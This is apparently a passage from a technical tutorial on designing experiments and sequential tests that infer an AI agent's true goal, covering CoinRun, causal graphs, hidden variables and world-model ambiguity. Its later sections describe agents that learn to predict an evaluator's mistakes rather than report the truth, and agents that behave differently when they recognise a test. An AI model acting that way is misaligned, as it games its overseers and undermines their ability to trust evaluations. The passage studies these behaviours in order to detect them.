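An adaptive design depends on its early results being right. If each intervention on the 64-variable path has a 5 per cent chance of giving a wrong result, the chance that six in a row are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent.

Suppose the root is at 29, but the first result wrongly places it to the right of 32. The experimenter next randomises 48, 40, 36 and 34, and each result correctly shows that the root is further left. Only variable 33 remains, so it appears to be the root. Randomising 33 would expose the mistake, because only one neighbour would respond instead of both. The path's verification number is 1, so this check takes a single intervention and is worth including in the plan.

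The fixed design is less vulnerable because its results overlap. The results for variables to the left of the root should all show that the root is to the right, and vice versa. One wrong result in the middle of a long run of correct ones therefore stands out, although a mistake next to the root may go unnoticed.

The warm-up offers similar protection when the aim is to infer rewards. In Villin and colleagues' experiments with arbitrarily diverse sets, using a third of the runs for the warm-up raised the final loss by about 15 per cent compared with no warm-up. They describe it as a safeguard against poor early estimates that sacrifices little. Their simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumed, so the safeguard may be more useful with a trained agent that does not.

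Choosing experiments as results come in can also make it harder to notice that the true goal is missing from the list of candidates, because the experimenter tests only environments where the listed goals disagree and stops once one clearly fits best. Testing the agent in a few randomly chosen environments gives the experimenter some chance of seeing behavior that none of the listed goals explains.

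### Comparing the costs

Whether it is worth adapting depends on what the experimenter has to pay for. A simple model, which comes from none of the studies, is:

```
total cost =   setup × experiments
             + cost of changing a variable × interventions
             + cost of a run × trials
             + (waiting + computation) × rounds
```

Setup should include any environment the experimenter builds but never uses. Some variables may also take more resources to change than others, and Ghassami and colleagues cite work on designs that account for this.

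Choosing the next experiment can take a lot of computation. To choose the next environment at round k, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has to find a number of optimal policies proportional to k times the number of environments. With 100 mazes, that is on the order of 2,000 policies at round 20. Villin and colleagues choose using policies they have already calculated, but they still have to solve each maze used so far many times to update the reward estimate. This is quick for a maze of 49 squares, but could be impractical if each policy required training a network.

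The price test with 64 possible switching points shows how the balance can change. In one version, a simulated mouse chooses between cheese and a dish. In the other, a warehouse robot chooses between a parcel and its charger, and staff have to move shelves to change the distance. All the costs are assumed, and an hour of waiting counts the same as an hour of work:

| Cost in hours | Simulated mouse | Warehouse robot |
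|---|---|---|
| Setup, per experiment | 0.05 | 3 |
| Changing the distance, per experiment | 0 | 1 |
| Trials, per experiment | 0.05 (100 runs) | 1 (10 runs) |
| Waiting, per round | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Computation, per round | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each experiment therefore costs 0.1 hours for the mouse and 5 hours for the robot, and each round costs 8 hours for either. The totals are:

| Design | Experiments | Simulated mouse | Warehouse robot |
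|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 63 | 14.3 hours | 323 hours |
| Two rounds | 14 | 17.4 hours | 86 hours |
| Three rounds | 9 | 24.9 hours | 69 hours |
| Six rounds, halving each time | 6 | 48.6 hours | 78 hours |

For the mouse, the fixed design takes the fewest hours even though it uses the most experiments. A second round would save 49 experiments, or 4.9 hours, but the round itself would take 8 hours. For the robot, the same 49 experiments take 245 hours, so a second round is worthwhile. So is a third, which saves 5 more experiments, or 25 hours. Each further round saves only one experiment, or 5 hours, which is less than the round takes, so the robot's testers should stop at three rounds.

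## How many trials each experiment needs

The three room tests for eight candidate goals assumed that an agent pursuing the lamp always enters the room with the lamp. Real agents are less consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus gave language-model agents the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten attempts. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero did not remove the variation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42 per cent of agent configurations finished their task in some runs but not in others.

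An experiment therefore needs several trials. How many depends mostly on how far apart the candidate goals' predictions are.

### Updating the odds after each run

Suppose a coin-seeker would collect the coin in 90 per cent of levels and an end-seeker in 10 per cent. As before, each independent run multiplies the odds for the coin-seeker by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the result's probability for a coin-seeker divided by its probability for an end-seeker. A collected coin therefore multiplies the odds by 9, and a missed coin divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, one miss would lower the odds to 1/9, and four collected coins would then raise them to 1, 9, 81 and 729.

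In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) based a stopping rule on this ratio. The experimenter decides how often a wrong answer is acceptable, then runs trials until the ratio passes a limit in either direction. For a 1 per cent error rate either way, the limits are 99 to 1 for the coin-seeker and 99 to 1 against. In this example, the experimenter stops once one kind of result leads the other by three.

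Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer trials on average, whichever of the two goals the agent has.

### Calculating the expected number of trials

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each run adds or subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2, and the experimenter stops when the total reaches ln 99, or about 4.6, in either direction. If the agent is a coin-seeker, the average amount added per run is

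```
D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76
```

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two predictions. The average final total equals the average number of runs multiplied by D, a result known as Wald's lemma, which IISc's *lecture 16*, from the Indian Institute of Science, uses for the same calculation. The total ends near +4.6 in 99 per cent of tests and near −4.6 in the other 1 per cent, so its average is 0.98 × 4.6, or 4.5. Therefore

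```
expected trials ≈ 0.98 × ln(99) / D = 4.5 / D
```

More generally, the expected number of trials is roughly the logarithm of the tolerated error odds divided by the divergence. The table applies the formula to several pairs of predictions:

| Predicted rates | Divergence | Trials at 1% error | Trials at 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.76 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.83 | 5 | 8 |
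| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.34 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 56 | 85 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.02 | 224 | 343 |

These figures are slightly low because the last trial usually carries the total past the limit. For a target error rate of 1 per cent, the exact averages are 3.7 trials for the first row and 59 for the fourth. The additional trials bring the actual error rates below 1 per cent.

An experimenter who fixed the number of trials in advance would need 5 for the first row and about 130 for the fourth. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a similar saving from Wald's test when checking whether an AI agent's success rate is still 90 per cent or has fallen to 80. A fixed design takes 109 trials, while Wald's test takes about 52 on average if the rate is still 90 per cent.

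### Why a sharper test beats more trials

Cutting the tolerated error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about 50 per cent more trials. Moving the predictions from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 cuts the exact average from 59 trials to 3.7. When a result is unclear, it usually makes sense to redesign the environment before running more trials.

In CoinRun, for example, the earlier calculation assumed that a coin-seeker collects a randomly placed coin 90 per cent of the time and an end-seeker 55.5 per cent. At 1 per cent error, Wald's test then takes about 16 trials if the agent is a coin-seeker and 11 if it is an end-seeker. The numbers differ because the divergence depends on which goal is true. If the coin is on a side ledge, where an end-seeker would get it only 5 per cent of the time, two or three trials are enough.

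A new environment isn't always the better choice. If a run takes a second and a new environment takes a week, it's better to do 224 runs. And a ledge that the agent can barely reach would lower the coin-seeker's rate too.

### When neither prediction is right

Wald and Wolfowitz's result covers only the two predicted rates. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test can lose its advantage at other rates. Suppose the predictions are 0.6 and 0.4, but the agent has a mixed goal and collects the coin half the time. The odds then drift up and down without favouring either goal. The test takes 144 trials on average, more than the fixed design, and then chooses one of two wrong answers. Limiting the number of trials helps, because reaching the limit is a sign that the true goal may be missing from the list.

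A candidate goal may predict a range of rates instead of a single rate. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) shows that the same formula still applies for very small error rates, with D measured to the closest prediction in the range. If an end-seeker might collect anywhere from 5 to 55.5 per cent of coins, the experimenter should plan for 55.5 per cent.

### Fixed numbers of trials

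A fixed number of trials is easier to schedule, and it suits an experimenter who wants to measure a rate instead of choosing between two predictions. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a rate p measured over n independent trials is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50 per cent, the 135 test questions that Mishra and colleagues used give a margin of about 8 points either way. That margin is narrow enough to detect a jump from 26 to 94 per cent but too wide to distinguish 50 from 55.

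Comparing two agents takes more data unless both face the same situations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, where two models that score around 50 per cent must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each can reduce the required difference to 2 to 4 points. For the same reason, a tester should run a suspect mouse and a reference mouse through the same mazes.

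With a fixed design, it is a mistake to check the results along the way and stop when they look convincing. An experimenter who applies an ordinary 5 per cent significance test after each of ten equal batches will find a false effect about 19 per cent of the time. Wald's limits allow for a check after every run. For trials that come in batches, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials that sets a stricter threshold at every check. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, stopping at a margin of 2.5 points saved 80 per cent of the computation.

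### Behaviour that never appears

Suppose a warehouse robot delivers its parcel in all 300 trials and never abandons it for the charger. The true rate of abandonment may still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 trials without abandonment would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. More generally, after n trials without the behaviour, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

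Ruling out rare behaviour therefore takes many trials. Showing that the robot abandons fewer than 1 parcel in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs in which it abandons none. This limit applies only to the conditions tested. If the battery was full in every run, the results do not show what the robot does when the charge is low.

### When ten tests must all be right

If ten independent tests each have a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. Dividing the tolerated error of 1 per cent by the number of tests allows each test 0.1 per cent and keeps the overall chance to at most 1 per cent, even if the errors are related. For predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, each test then needs about 85 trials instead of 56.

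Each of the three room tests would need an error rate of about 0.33 per cent. Together they would take roughly 10 trials if the agent enters the right room 90 per cent of the time, and 210 if it does so 60 per cent of the time.

Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, study a close relative of this problem, in which an evaluator has to find out which of M known language models is behind an interface. They prove that the number of trials need not exceed

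```
(M − 1) × (8/η²) × ln((M − 1)/δ)      (the part after the first × is rounded up)
```

Here δ is the tolerated error and η measures how well the available tests separate the most similar pair of candidates. For a test with two outcomes, η is twice the difference between the predicted rates. With eight candidates and 1 per cent error, the limit is 147 trials if the predicted rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and 2,296 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. These figures are much higher than those for the room tests, partly because the proof compares candidates two at a time in a knockout.

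The arithmetic so far has taken the predicted rates as given. Das and Gupta estimate them by running the known models first. An experimenter could do the same for goals by training one reference agent for each candidate, although this extrapolates from their work. Suppose there are eight reference agents and three environments, and the experimenter wants to be 99 per cent sure of keeping every pair with η of at least 1.6 and accepting none below 1.2. Their formula gives 1,112 runs of each agent in each environment, or nearly 27,000 in all. The formula is cautious, but estimating the predicted rates may well take more runs than testing the agent.

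### Runs, layouts and training seeds

A hundred trials can mean a hundred runs in one maze, one run in each of a hundred mazes, or one run of each of a hundred separately trained agents. They support different claims:

| What the experimenter repeats | What the result describes |
|---|---|
| Runs of one agent in one layout | That agent in that layout |
| One agent in many randomly drawn layouts | That agent in layouts of that kind |
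| Many agents trained with different random seeds, each in many layouts | The training method |

If the agent and the simulator are both deterministic, a hundred runs in one layout all give the same result. Even with some randomness, repeating a few layouts can be wasteful. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese 90 per cent of the time in half of all mazes and 10 per cent of the time in the other half. One run in each of 100 mazes estimates its overall success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ten runs in each of ten mazes give a standard error of 13 points, which is no better than about 15 runs in separate mazes. Wald's test assumes independent trials, so it is safest to draw a new layout for each one.

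*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for language models, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is harder to estimate. Repeated answers are still useful. Wang found that when two language models answer the same questions, the variation between a model's answers to one question usually matters more than the variation between questions.

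More runs of one agent cannot show what the training method tends to produce. On black backgrounds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, then offered them a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colours, with many showing no strong preference. Testing only one of them, however thoroughly, could have given a misleading picture of the other 99.

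They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one training run in 500 produces such an agent, a study of 100 agents has only an 18 per cent chance of including one. They warn that a claim about one trained network may not hold after retraining with another seed.

Language-model studies often use few seeds, and Mishra and colleagues used three. After biased training, Llama 3.1-8B worked out the right number but chose the wrong option on an average of 16 per cent of questions, with a standard deviation of 11 points between seeds. Sampling error on a 135-question test would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points. Even if all three agents pursue the proxy, the training method might produce such agents only 37 per cent of the time (the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence).

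The other seeds matter little to someone deciding whether to use one particular agent. That person needs to test that agent, and test it again if anyone retrains it.

### Learning causal graphs from few trials

The counts for causal graphs also assumed unlimited trials. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*, drop this assumption for interventions but keep it for observation. For each set of variables in a separating system, they list every way the arrows between that set and the remaining variables could point. They then calculate the results to expect under each possibility if the experimenter intervenes on the set, and update the probabilities of all the possibilities after each trial.

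They prove that the true possibility reaches a probability of at least 1 − γ, with a chance of at least 1 − δ, if the number of trials for that set is

```
(2β²/D²) × ln(2^((k+1)d)/δ)  +  (2/D) × ln(2^(kd) × (1 − γ)(1 − p)/(pγ))
```

- D is the smallest divergence between the predictions of any two possibilities.
- β is the largest logarithm of a likelihood ratio that a single trial can produce.
- k is the largest number of variables in a set, and d is the largest number of links any variable has.
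- p is the probability given to the true possibility at the start.

In the simplest case, a single link could point either way, both directions are equally likely, and γ and δ are 1 per cent. The formula then gives about 25 trials for predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 430 for 0.6 and 0.4. Both numbers are far above Wald's averages because the formula gives a loose guarantee, made in advance. If there are several sets, δ has to be divided among them, as with the ten tests, so five sets would raise the 430 trials to about 510 per set.

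Intervening on more variables at once reduces the number of experiments, but under the formula, the number of possibilities to track can also grow as fast as 2^(kd). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes unmanageable on large, dense graphs. In simulations with five to seven variables, their method needed far fewer interventional trials than three other methods to reach the same accuracy.

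The method would not work on data from ordinary CoinRun. It predicts the results of interventions from observation, so it needs every combination of values to occur sometimes, but the coin is always at the end of the level.

The number of trials can be small for systems that work like a row of dominoes. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) considers blocking one component at a time and recording which others still activate. Anything downstream of the blocked component always stays off, so a mistake happens only if an unaffected component stays off by chance in every trial. With N components, n trials per intervention, and a probability of at least q that each unaffected component activates in a trial, the chance of any mistake is at most N(N − 1) × e^(−qn). For eight components and q at one half, 18 trials per intervention keep that chance below 1 per cent. Doubling the number of components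 raises the requirement to 21 trials.

Without such a structure, learning a graph can take much more data. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) compared methods in simulations with 10,000 and 1,000 trials per intervention, and most did somewhat worse with 1,000. A tester who can run a warehouse robot only ten times is better off testing a single arrow in the graph, in an environment where the robot's expected behaviour differs greatly depending on the answer.

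## What hidden variables do to the count

Most of the counts so far assume that the experimenter records everything that matters. But the experimenter may be unable to observe a cause in the environment, the agent's values or beliefs, or the right answer to the question the agent is answering. More experiments make up for only some of these gaps.

### A hidden cause of two things at once

Suppose a warehouse robot often drives slowly when a warning light is on. The light may slow the robot, or the light and the robot's speed may both depend on a latent (unrecorded) variable, such as the time of day. Say half the runs take place in the evening, when the light is on 90 per cent of the time and the robot is slow 80 per cent of the time. During the day, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. (These figures are invented.) The robot is then slow in 74 per cent of runs with the light on and 26 per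 cent with it off, even though the light has no effect on it.

This is *confounding*, and randomisation removes it. If a coin toss sets the light, the robot is slow half the time whichever way the coin lands. A single experiment is therefore usually enough to test one suspected feature, with or without latent variables.

Elahi and colleagues give an abstract example of an exception, which can be illustrated with a switch, a lamp and a robot. A hidden setting is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the lamp copies the switch and the robot turns the way the lamp indicates. If it is 1, the lamp shows the opposite of the switch and the robot turns the other way. Setting the switch controls the robot completely, because the two reversals cancel out. The lamp directly affects the robot, but an experimenter who sets the lamp sees the robot turn left half the time whatever the lamp shows. In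 a simulator, the experimenter could replay a run with the same hidden setting and change only the lamp, and the robot would then turn the other way every time.

Randomisation also fails if the intervention changes something else as well, as when moving the cheese changed two distances at once. In a warehouse, staff who move a parcel may leave the aisle lights on. A robot that is responding to the lights will then seem to be responding to the parcel, and repeating the experiment will not correct the error.

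A sham intervention can expose side effects like this. The staff walk to the shelf, lift the parcel and put it back in the same place. If the robot's route changes anyway, something about the visit is affecting it. Such controls add at most one experiment for each intervention, but they catch only the side effects that the sham reproduces.

### Finding the whole graph when latents are possible

Mapping an entire causal graph is harder. Without latent variables, an experimenter can find some directions by elimination. If X and Y are linked and X does not affect Y, then Y must affect X. That conclusion no longer follows if a latent variable could be causing the link.

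Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020) show in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* which experiments are needed when some variables are hidden. To find out which variables affect which, directly or through others, the experimenter needs two experiments for each pair, one that randomises the first variable but not the second and one that randomises the second but not the first. Every variable therefore has to be randomised at least once. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, 16 variables take 16 experiments instead of 15.

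If any number of variables can be randomised at once, the experimenter can give each variable a binary code and run two experiments per digit, one randomising the variables with a 1 in that position and the other randomising those with a 0. Sixteen variables need four digits, so this takes eight experiments. Six are enough if each variable is randomised in a different set of three experiments, since there are 20 such sets and none contains another. Five experiments were enough to find every arrow when there were no hidden variables, whereas these six show only which variables affect which others, not whether the effect is direct.

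Addanki and colleagues also consider variables that cost different amounts to change, and they intervene on the costliest ones in the fewest experiments. With six experiments and three interventions per variable, 16 variables need 48 interventions in total. Adding a seventh experiment cuts the total to 31, because the costliest variable can have an experiment to itself and each of the other 15 can be randomised in a different pair of the remaining six. When costs differ, their method finds a design that costs at most twice the minimum, if allowed enough experiments.

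Finding every direct arrow and every latent takes many more. Addanki and colleagues cite an earlier bound by Kocaoglu and colleagues (2017), which is of the order of

```
min(d × log²(n), ℓ) + d² × log(n)
```

where n is the number of observed variables, d is the largest number of links that any variable has, and ℓ is the length of the longest chain of arrows. For 16 variables in a chain, this comes to 15 + 16 = 31, ignoring constant factors. When latents were ruled out, observation and one experiment were enough for the same chain.

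The d² makes this bound very large if even one variable has many links. If one variable affects each of the other 15 and there are no other arrows, the bound is about 900. Addanki and colleagues' own bound is of the order of n × τ × log(n) + n × log(n), which gives 64 in this case. For a pair of variables, τ counts the variables that two arrows point into on a path between the pair and that also affect one of the pair, directly or through others. Comparing only runs in which such a variable has the same value can create a correlation between its causes, so the experimenter has to randomise it. In the example, no variable has two arrows pointing into it, so τ is 0.

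For some graphs, any fixed design needs a number of experiments proportional to n just to find the arrows between observed variables. Simultaneous interventions are therefore not guaranteed to keep the count logarithmic when there may be hidden variables.

Stronger assumptions help here too. *Disentangling Observed Causal Effects from Latent Confounders using Method of Moments* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, that the latent variables are independent of one another and do not follow a bell curve, and that interventions do not affect them (in a power network, for instance, switching a distributor does not change the weather). Observation plus one experiment per variable then reveals the arrows and the influence of the latents, so 16 variables take 16 experiments.

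### Why finding a latent takes more trials

An experimenter can detect a hidden variable by comparing what happens when a variable takes a value by itself with what happens when someone sets it to that value. Addanki and colleagues call this a *do-see test*. In the warehouse example, the robot is slow in 74 per cent of runs when the light happens to be on, but in 50 per cent when the experimenter turns it on. The difference shows that a hidden variable affects both the light and the robot's speed.

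The "see" half needs more data because the experimenter has to wait for the light to come on by itself. If that happens in only 5 per cent of runs, it takes about 20 runs to get one informative run, whereas every run is informative when the experimenter turns the light on.

Elahi and colleagues give formulas for the number of trials that guarantee a right answer. Suppose both variables are on-off, any real effect is at least 20 percentage points and each estimate has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Testing whether one variable affects another then takes about 1,300 trials in each condition. Testing for a hidden variable without setting the light takes about 55,000 trials if the light comes on 5 per cent of the time, or about 5,400 if it is on half the time. These guarantees are cautious, but testing for a hidden variable does take more trials than testing for an effect.

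Someone who only wants to know whether an agent responds to the light can skip the do-see test and set the light at random.

### Two world models that fit the same data

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict what an agent will do in a situation that nobody has tried. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its *world model* (its beliefs about causes and effects) implies is best, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct for the training environment.

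In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is coded 0 or 1, and on a latent variable that divides patients into five equally common types. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Two different world models fit everything that happened in training:

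| Patient type | Pressure in training | In training: does A work? B? | Pressure fixed at 1, first model: A? B? | Pressure fixed at 1, second model: A? B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

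An AI with the first model will choose B for the new patients, and one with the second will choose A. The models agree on types 1 and 4, whose pressure was 1 in training. They differ on the other three types, because nobody has seen how those types respond when their pressure is 1.

The disagreement has limits. Among the 40 per cent of patients whose pressure was already 1, B worked for everyone and A worked for half, which gives B a lead of 0.2 across all patients. If A would work and B would fail for all of the remaining 60 per cent, B's overall lead would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the reverse were true, it would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other is ahead even in its own worst case, and neither is, because B's lead could be as low as −0.4 and A's as low as −0.8.

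Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out A if and only if

```
P(pressure 1 and success | B)  >  P(pressure 1 and success | A) + P(pressure 0 | A)
```

The left side is B's success rate if B fails for every patient whose response is unknown. The right side is A's success rate if A works for all of them. In the example, the inequality would require 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6.

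If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the condition implies that the observer can rule out A only if q is greater than 1/(1 + g), where q is the share of training cases with pressure 1 and g is B's lead in success rate among those cases. With a lead of 50 percentage points, more than two thirds of the training cases must already have pressure 1, as in the new situation. Even with the largest possible lead, more than half must.

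In ordinary CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so q is 0 and no amount of training behaviour can rule anything out. An experimenter who moves the coin and watches the agent does not need the theorem for that situation, but may still need it for situations that are impractical to test.

### When the agent values something nobody recorded

These limits assume that the observer can record what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI may instead have learned a proxy, such as its own estimate of how the disease is progressing. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, the lead of either treatment over the other could be as low as −1, the worst possible value.

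Bellot and colleagues show that knowing how recorded success relates to the AI's own standard helps a little. Suppose at least 90 per cent of recorded successes also meet that standard. Pressure was 1 and B worked in 40 per cent of cases, so B met the AI's standard in at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of cases. B's lead could therefore be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, and A's as low as 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

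Raising the 90 per cent to 100 would improve the first figure only to −0.6, still below the original −0.4, because the AI might also value some outcomes that the hospital records as failures. To predict what a proxy-seeking agent will do, an observer has to know which failures it values as well as which successes.

Friedl and colleagues describe this result as covering only proxies that stay correlated with the intended goal after the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues say the result does not require knowing the relationship in the new environment, and their calculation uses only the relationship in training. But it uses that relationship in cases where pressure was already 1. In ordinary CoinRun, reaching the end and getting the coin always went together, but the coin was never anywhere else, so the limit would still be −1.

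The table compares the limits under different assumptions. The observer could rule out A if the middle figure were above 0, or B if the last figure were above 0.

| What the observer can assume | B's lead over A is at least | A's lead over B is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues the recorded outcome, and its beliefs fit the training data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but its beliefs may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
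| It pursues a proxy that counts at least 90 per cent of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a proxy with no known relationship to the outcome | −1 | −1 |
| It pursues the recorded outcome, but knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

The last row is their Theorem 3. If the AI learns that the causes of some variable have changed, but not how they changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever data it has. Information about the new environment can help. For example, if the AI and the observer both know that 90 per cent of the new patients have pressure 1, the first limit rises from −1 to −0.55, although the second stays at −1.

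More environments also narrow the limits, if the agent has learned the effects of its decisions in each of them. Suppose the new situation fixes two independent variables at values that each occurred in 80 per cent of training cases. Both values occurred together in 64 per cent, so ruling out a decision requires a lead of more than 56 points. An environment that fixes one of the variables raises the 64 per cent to 80 and reduces the required lead to 25 points. If an environment fixes both, the agent doesn't have to extrapolate and any lead is enough.

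These limits are worst cases over every world model that fits the data. A real agent probably has a less contrived model, so an observer who cannot rule out a decision may still have good reason to think it unlikely. The limits would also be narrower if the observer knew part of the causal graph, for instance that no latent variable affects both blood pressure and recovery after adjusting for age.

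### Wanting the wall or expecting the coin there

An agent that runs to the end wall may have the wrong goal of reaching the wall. Or it may have the right goal of getting the coin but falsely believe that the coin is at the wall, where it always was in training.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate false beliefs with football referees who rely on reports from linesmen. One trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, so he occasionally repeats their mistakes. Another wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal. Both are trying to make the right call, but to spectators the second looks just like a referee who wants one side to lose. Showing him a video replay would help to tell the difference, because only a mistaken referee would change his mind.

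The same approach works for the coin. The experimenter changes what the agent can see without changing where things are, and then does the reverse. The following predictions are for an invented agent that can remember what it has seen and search for things:

| Change | Wants the coin and expects it at the end | Wants the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coin to a side ledge, out of the agent's sight | Runs to the end, then searches | Runs to the end and stays |
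| Show the agent the coin on the ledge before it starts | Goes to the ledge | Runs to the end |
| Remove the coin while the agent is watching | Has no reason to run to the end | Runs to the end |

The first change alters only the facts, so both agents set off in the same direction, and the experimenter has to watch what they do when they arrive. The other two changes also alter the agents' beliefs.

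An agent might also want the coin but never have learned to recognise it outside its usual place. It would run to the end in all three tests and look like a wall-seeker. Armstrong and colleagues' agent, which jumped against the wall with the coin in plain view behind it, could in principle have had this problem. Looking inside the network may help to check for this, as it did for the mouse.

Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty. When an agent can see only part of its surroundings, an observer who wants to infer its rewards needs to know what the agent saw, where its beliefs started, and how it revised them. A standard assumption is that the agent revises its beliefs by the rules of probability:

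```
new belief in state s′  ∝  P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s
```

The sum runs over all the states s the agent might have been in, and "∝" means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The agent judges each option by its average reward, weighted by these beliefs.

An agent's choice depends on its belief multiplied by its reward, so one choice cannot separate the two. Suppose a coin may be behind a closed door on the left, and a gem worth 1 is in plain view on the right. One agent gives the coin a 40 per cent chance of being there and values it at 3, while another gives it a 60 per cent chance and values it at 2. Both expect 1.2 from the door, so both go left.

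To separate the agent's belief from the value it places on the coin, the experimenter can first open the door, so that the agent is certain of the coin, and increase the number of gems until the agent switches. This measures the coin's value. Repeating the series with the door closed then measures the belief. If the agent switches at 3 gems' worth with the door open and at 1.2 with it closed, its belief is 1.2/3, or 40 per cent. This method takes two series of tests instead of one, and it assumes that opening the door changes only what the agent believes and that two gems are worth twice as much as one.

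Giving the agent all the relevant information is often simpler. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that an agent's best guesses will be right once it is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. A false belief is then no longer a plausible explanation for its behavior. But the proof applies only to agents that adapt well to every possible change in their environment, which a network trained on one kind of level is unlikely to do.

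Some beliefs never affect behaviour, so no experiment can reveal them. Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI's belief that its decision would have served a particular person equally well if that person had belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with this belief.

### When the evaluator cannot check the answer

Two goals can also differ only where the person judging the agent cannot see the difference. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI system that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. It might learn to give its own best judgement or to predict what the engineer would say. They call the second kind of agent an *evaluation simulator*.

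The engineer's mistakes determine which of them training favours. Suppose the honest agent always knows whether the code is correct. With invented error rates, the two agents would score as follows:

| Engineer's labels in training | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong on 5 per cent of examples, always for the same kind of fault | 95% | 100% |
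| Wrong on 5 per cent of examples, at random | 95% | 95% |

Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 covers the second row. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do not have this effect because an agent cannot learn to predict them.

Theorem 5.2 covers the first row. Even if the evaluator is always right in training, training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training. The theorem applies the lemma on goal-environment ambiguity to evaluators, so, like the lemma, it shows only that this outcome is possible.

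The usual remedy, a test in which the goals lead to different behavior, can backfire here. If the same engineer scores the agents on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, the evaluation simulator gets full marks and the honest agent seems to make mistakes, so more tests of this kind would not help.

The tester needs to know something that the engineer does not. The tester can plant a fault in working code and keep an input that triggers it, and so know that the code is faulty without spotting the fault by reading. If the engineer would have approved the code, the honest agent reports it as faulty and the simulator reports it as correct, so a few clean examples could separate them. But an agent might also have learned to predict whoever knows most about the code, including the tester. It would report planted faults but not faults that nobody knows of.

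Some answers become easier to check over time. Friedl and colleagues mention the planet Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A tester could record an agent's answers now and score them when better tools arrive or when the code fails. This works best if the agent cannot predict what people will later learn.

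The theorems apply to training methods that depend only on behaviour, so evidence from inside the network could also help distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Friedl and colleagues suggest using this evidence as feedback in training. A tester might look for internal activity that distinguishes sound code from faulty code that the engineer would pass. But a simulator may keep track of both the truth and the engineer's opinion, so the tester would also have to change that activity and see whether the answer changes, as with the mouse's map of the cheese.

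### An agent that recognises the test

An agent may behave differently if it believes it is being tested. This belief is a latent variable for the experimenter, who can change the agent's surroundings but can't directly set how the agent interprets them.

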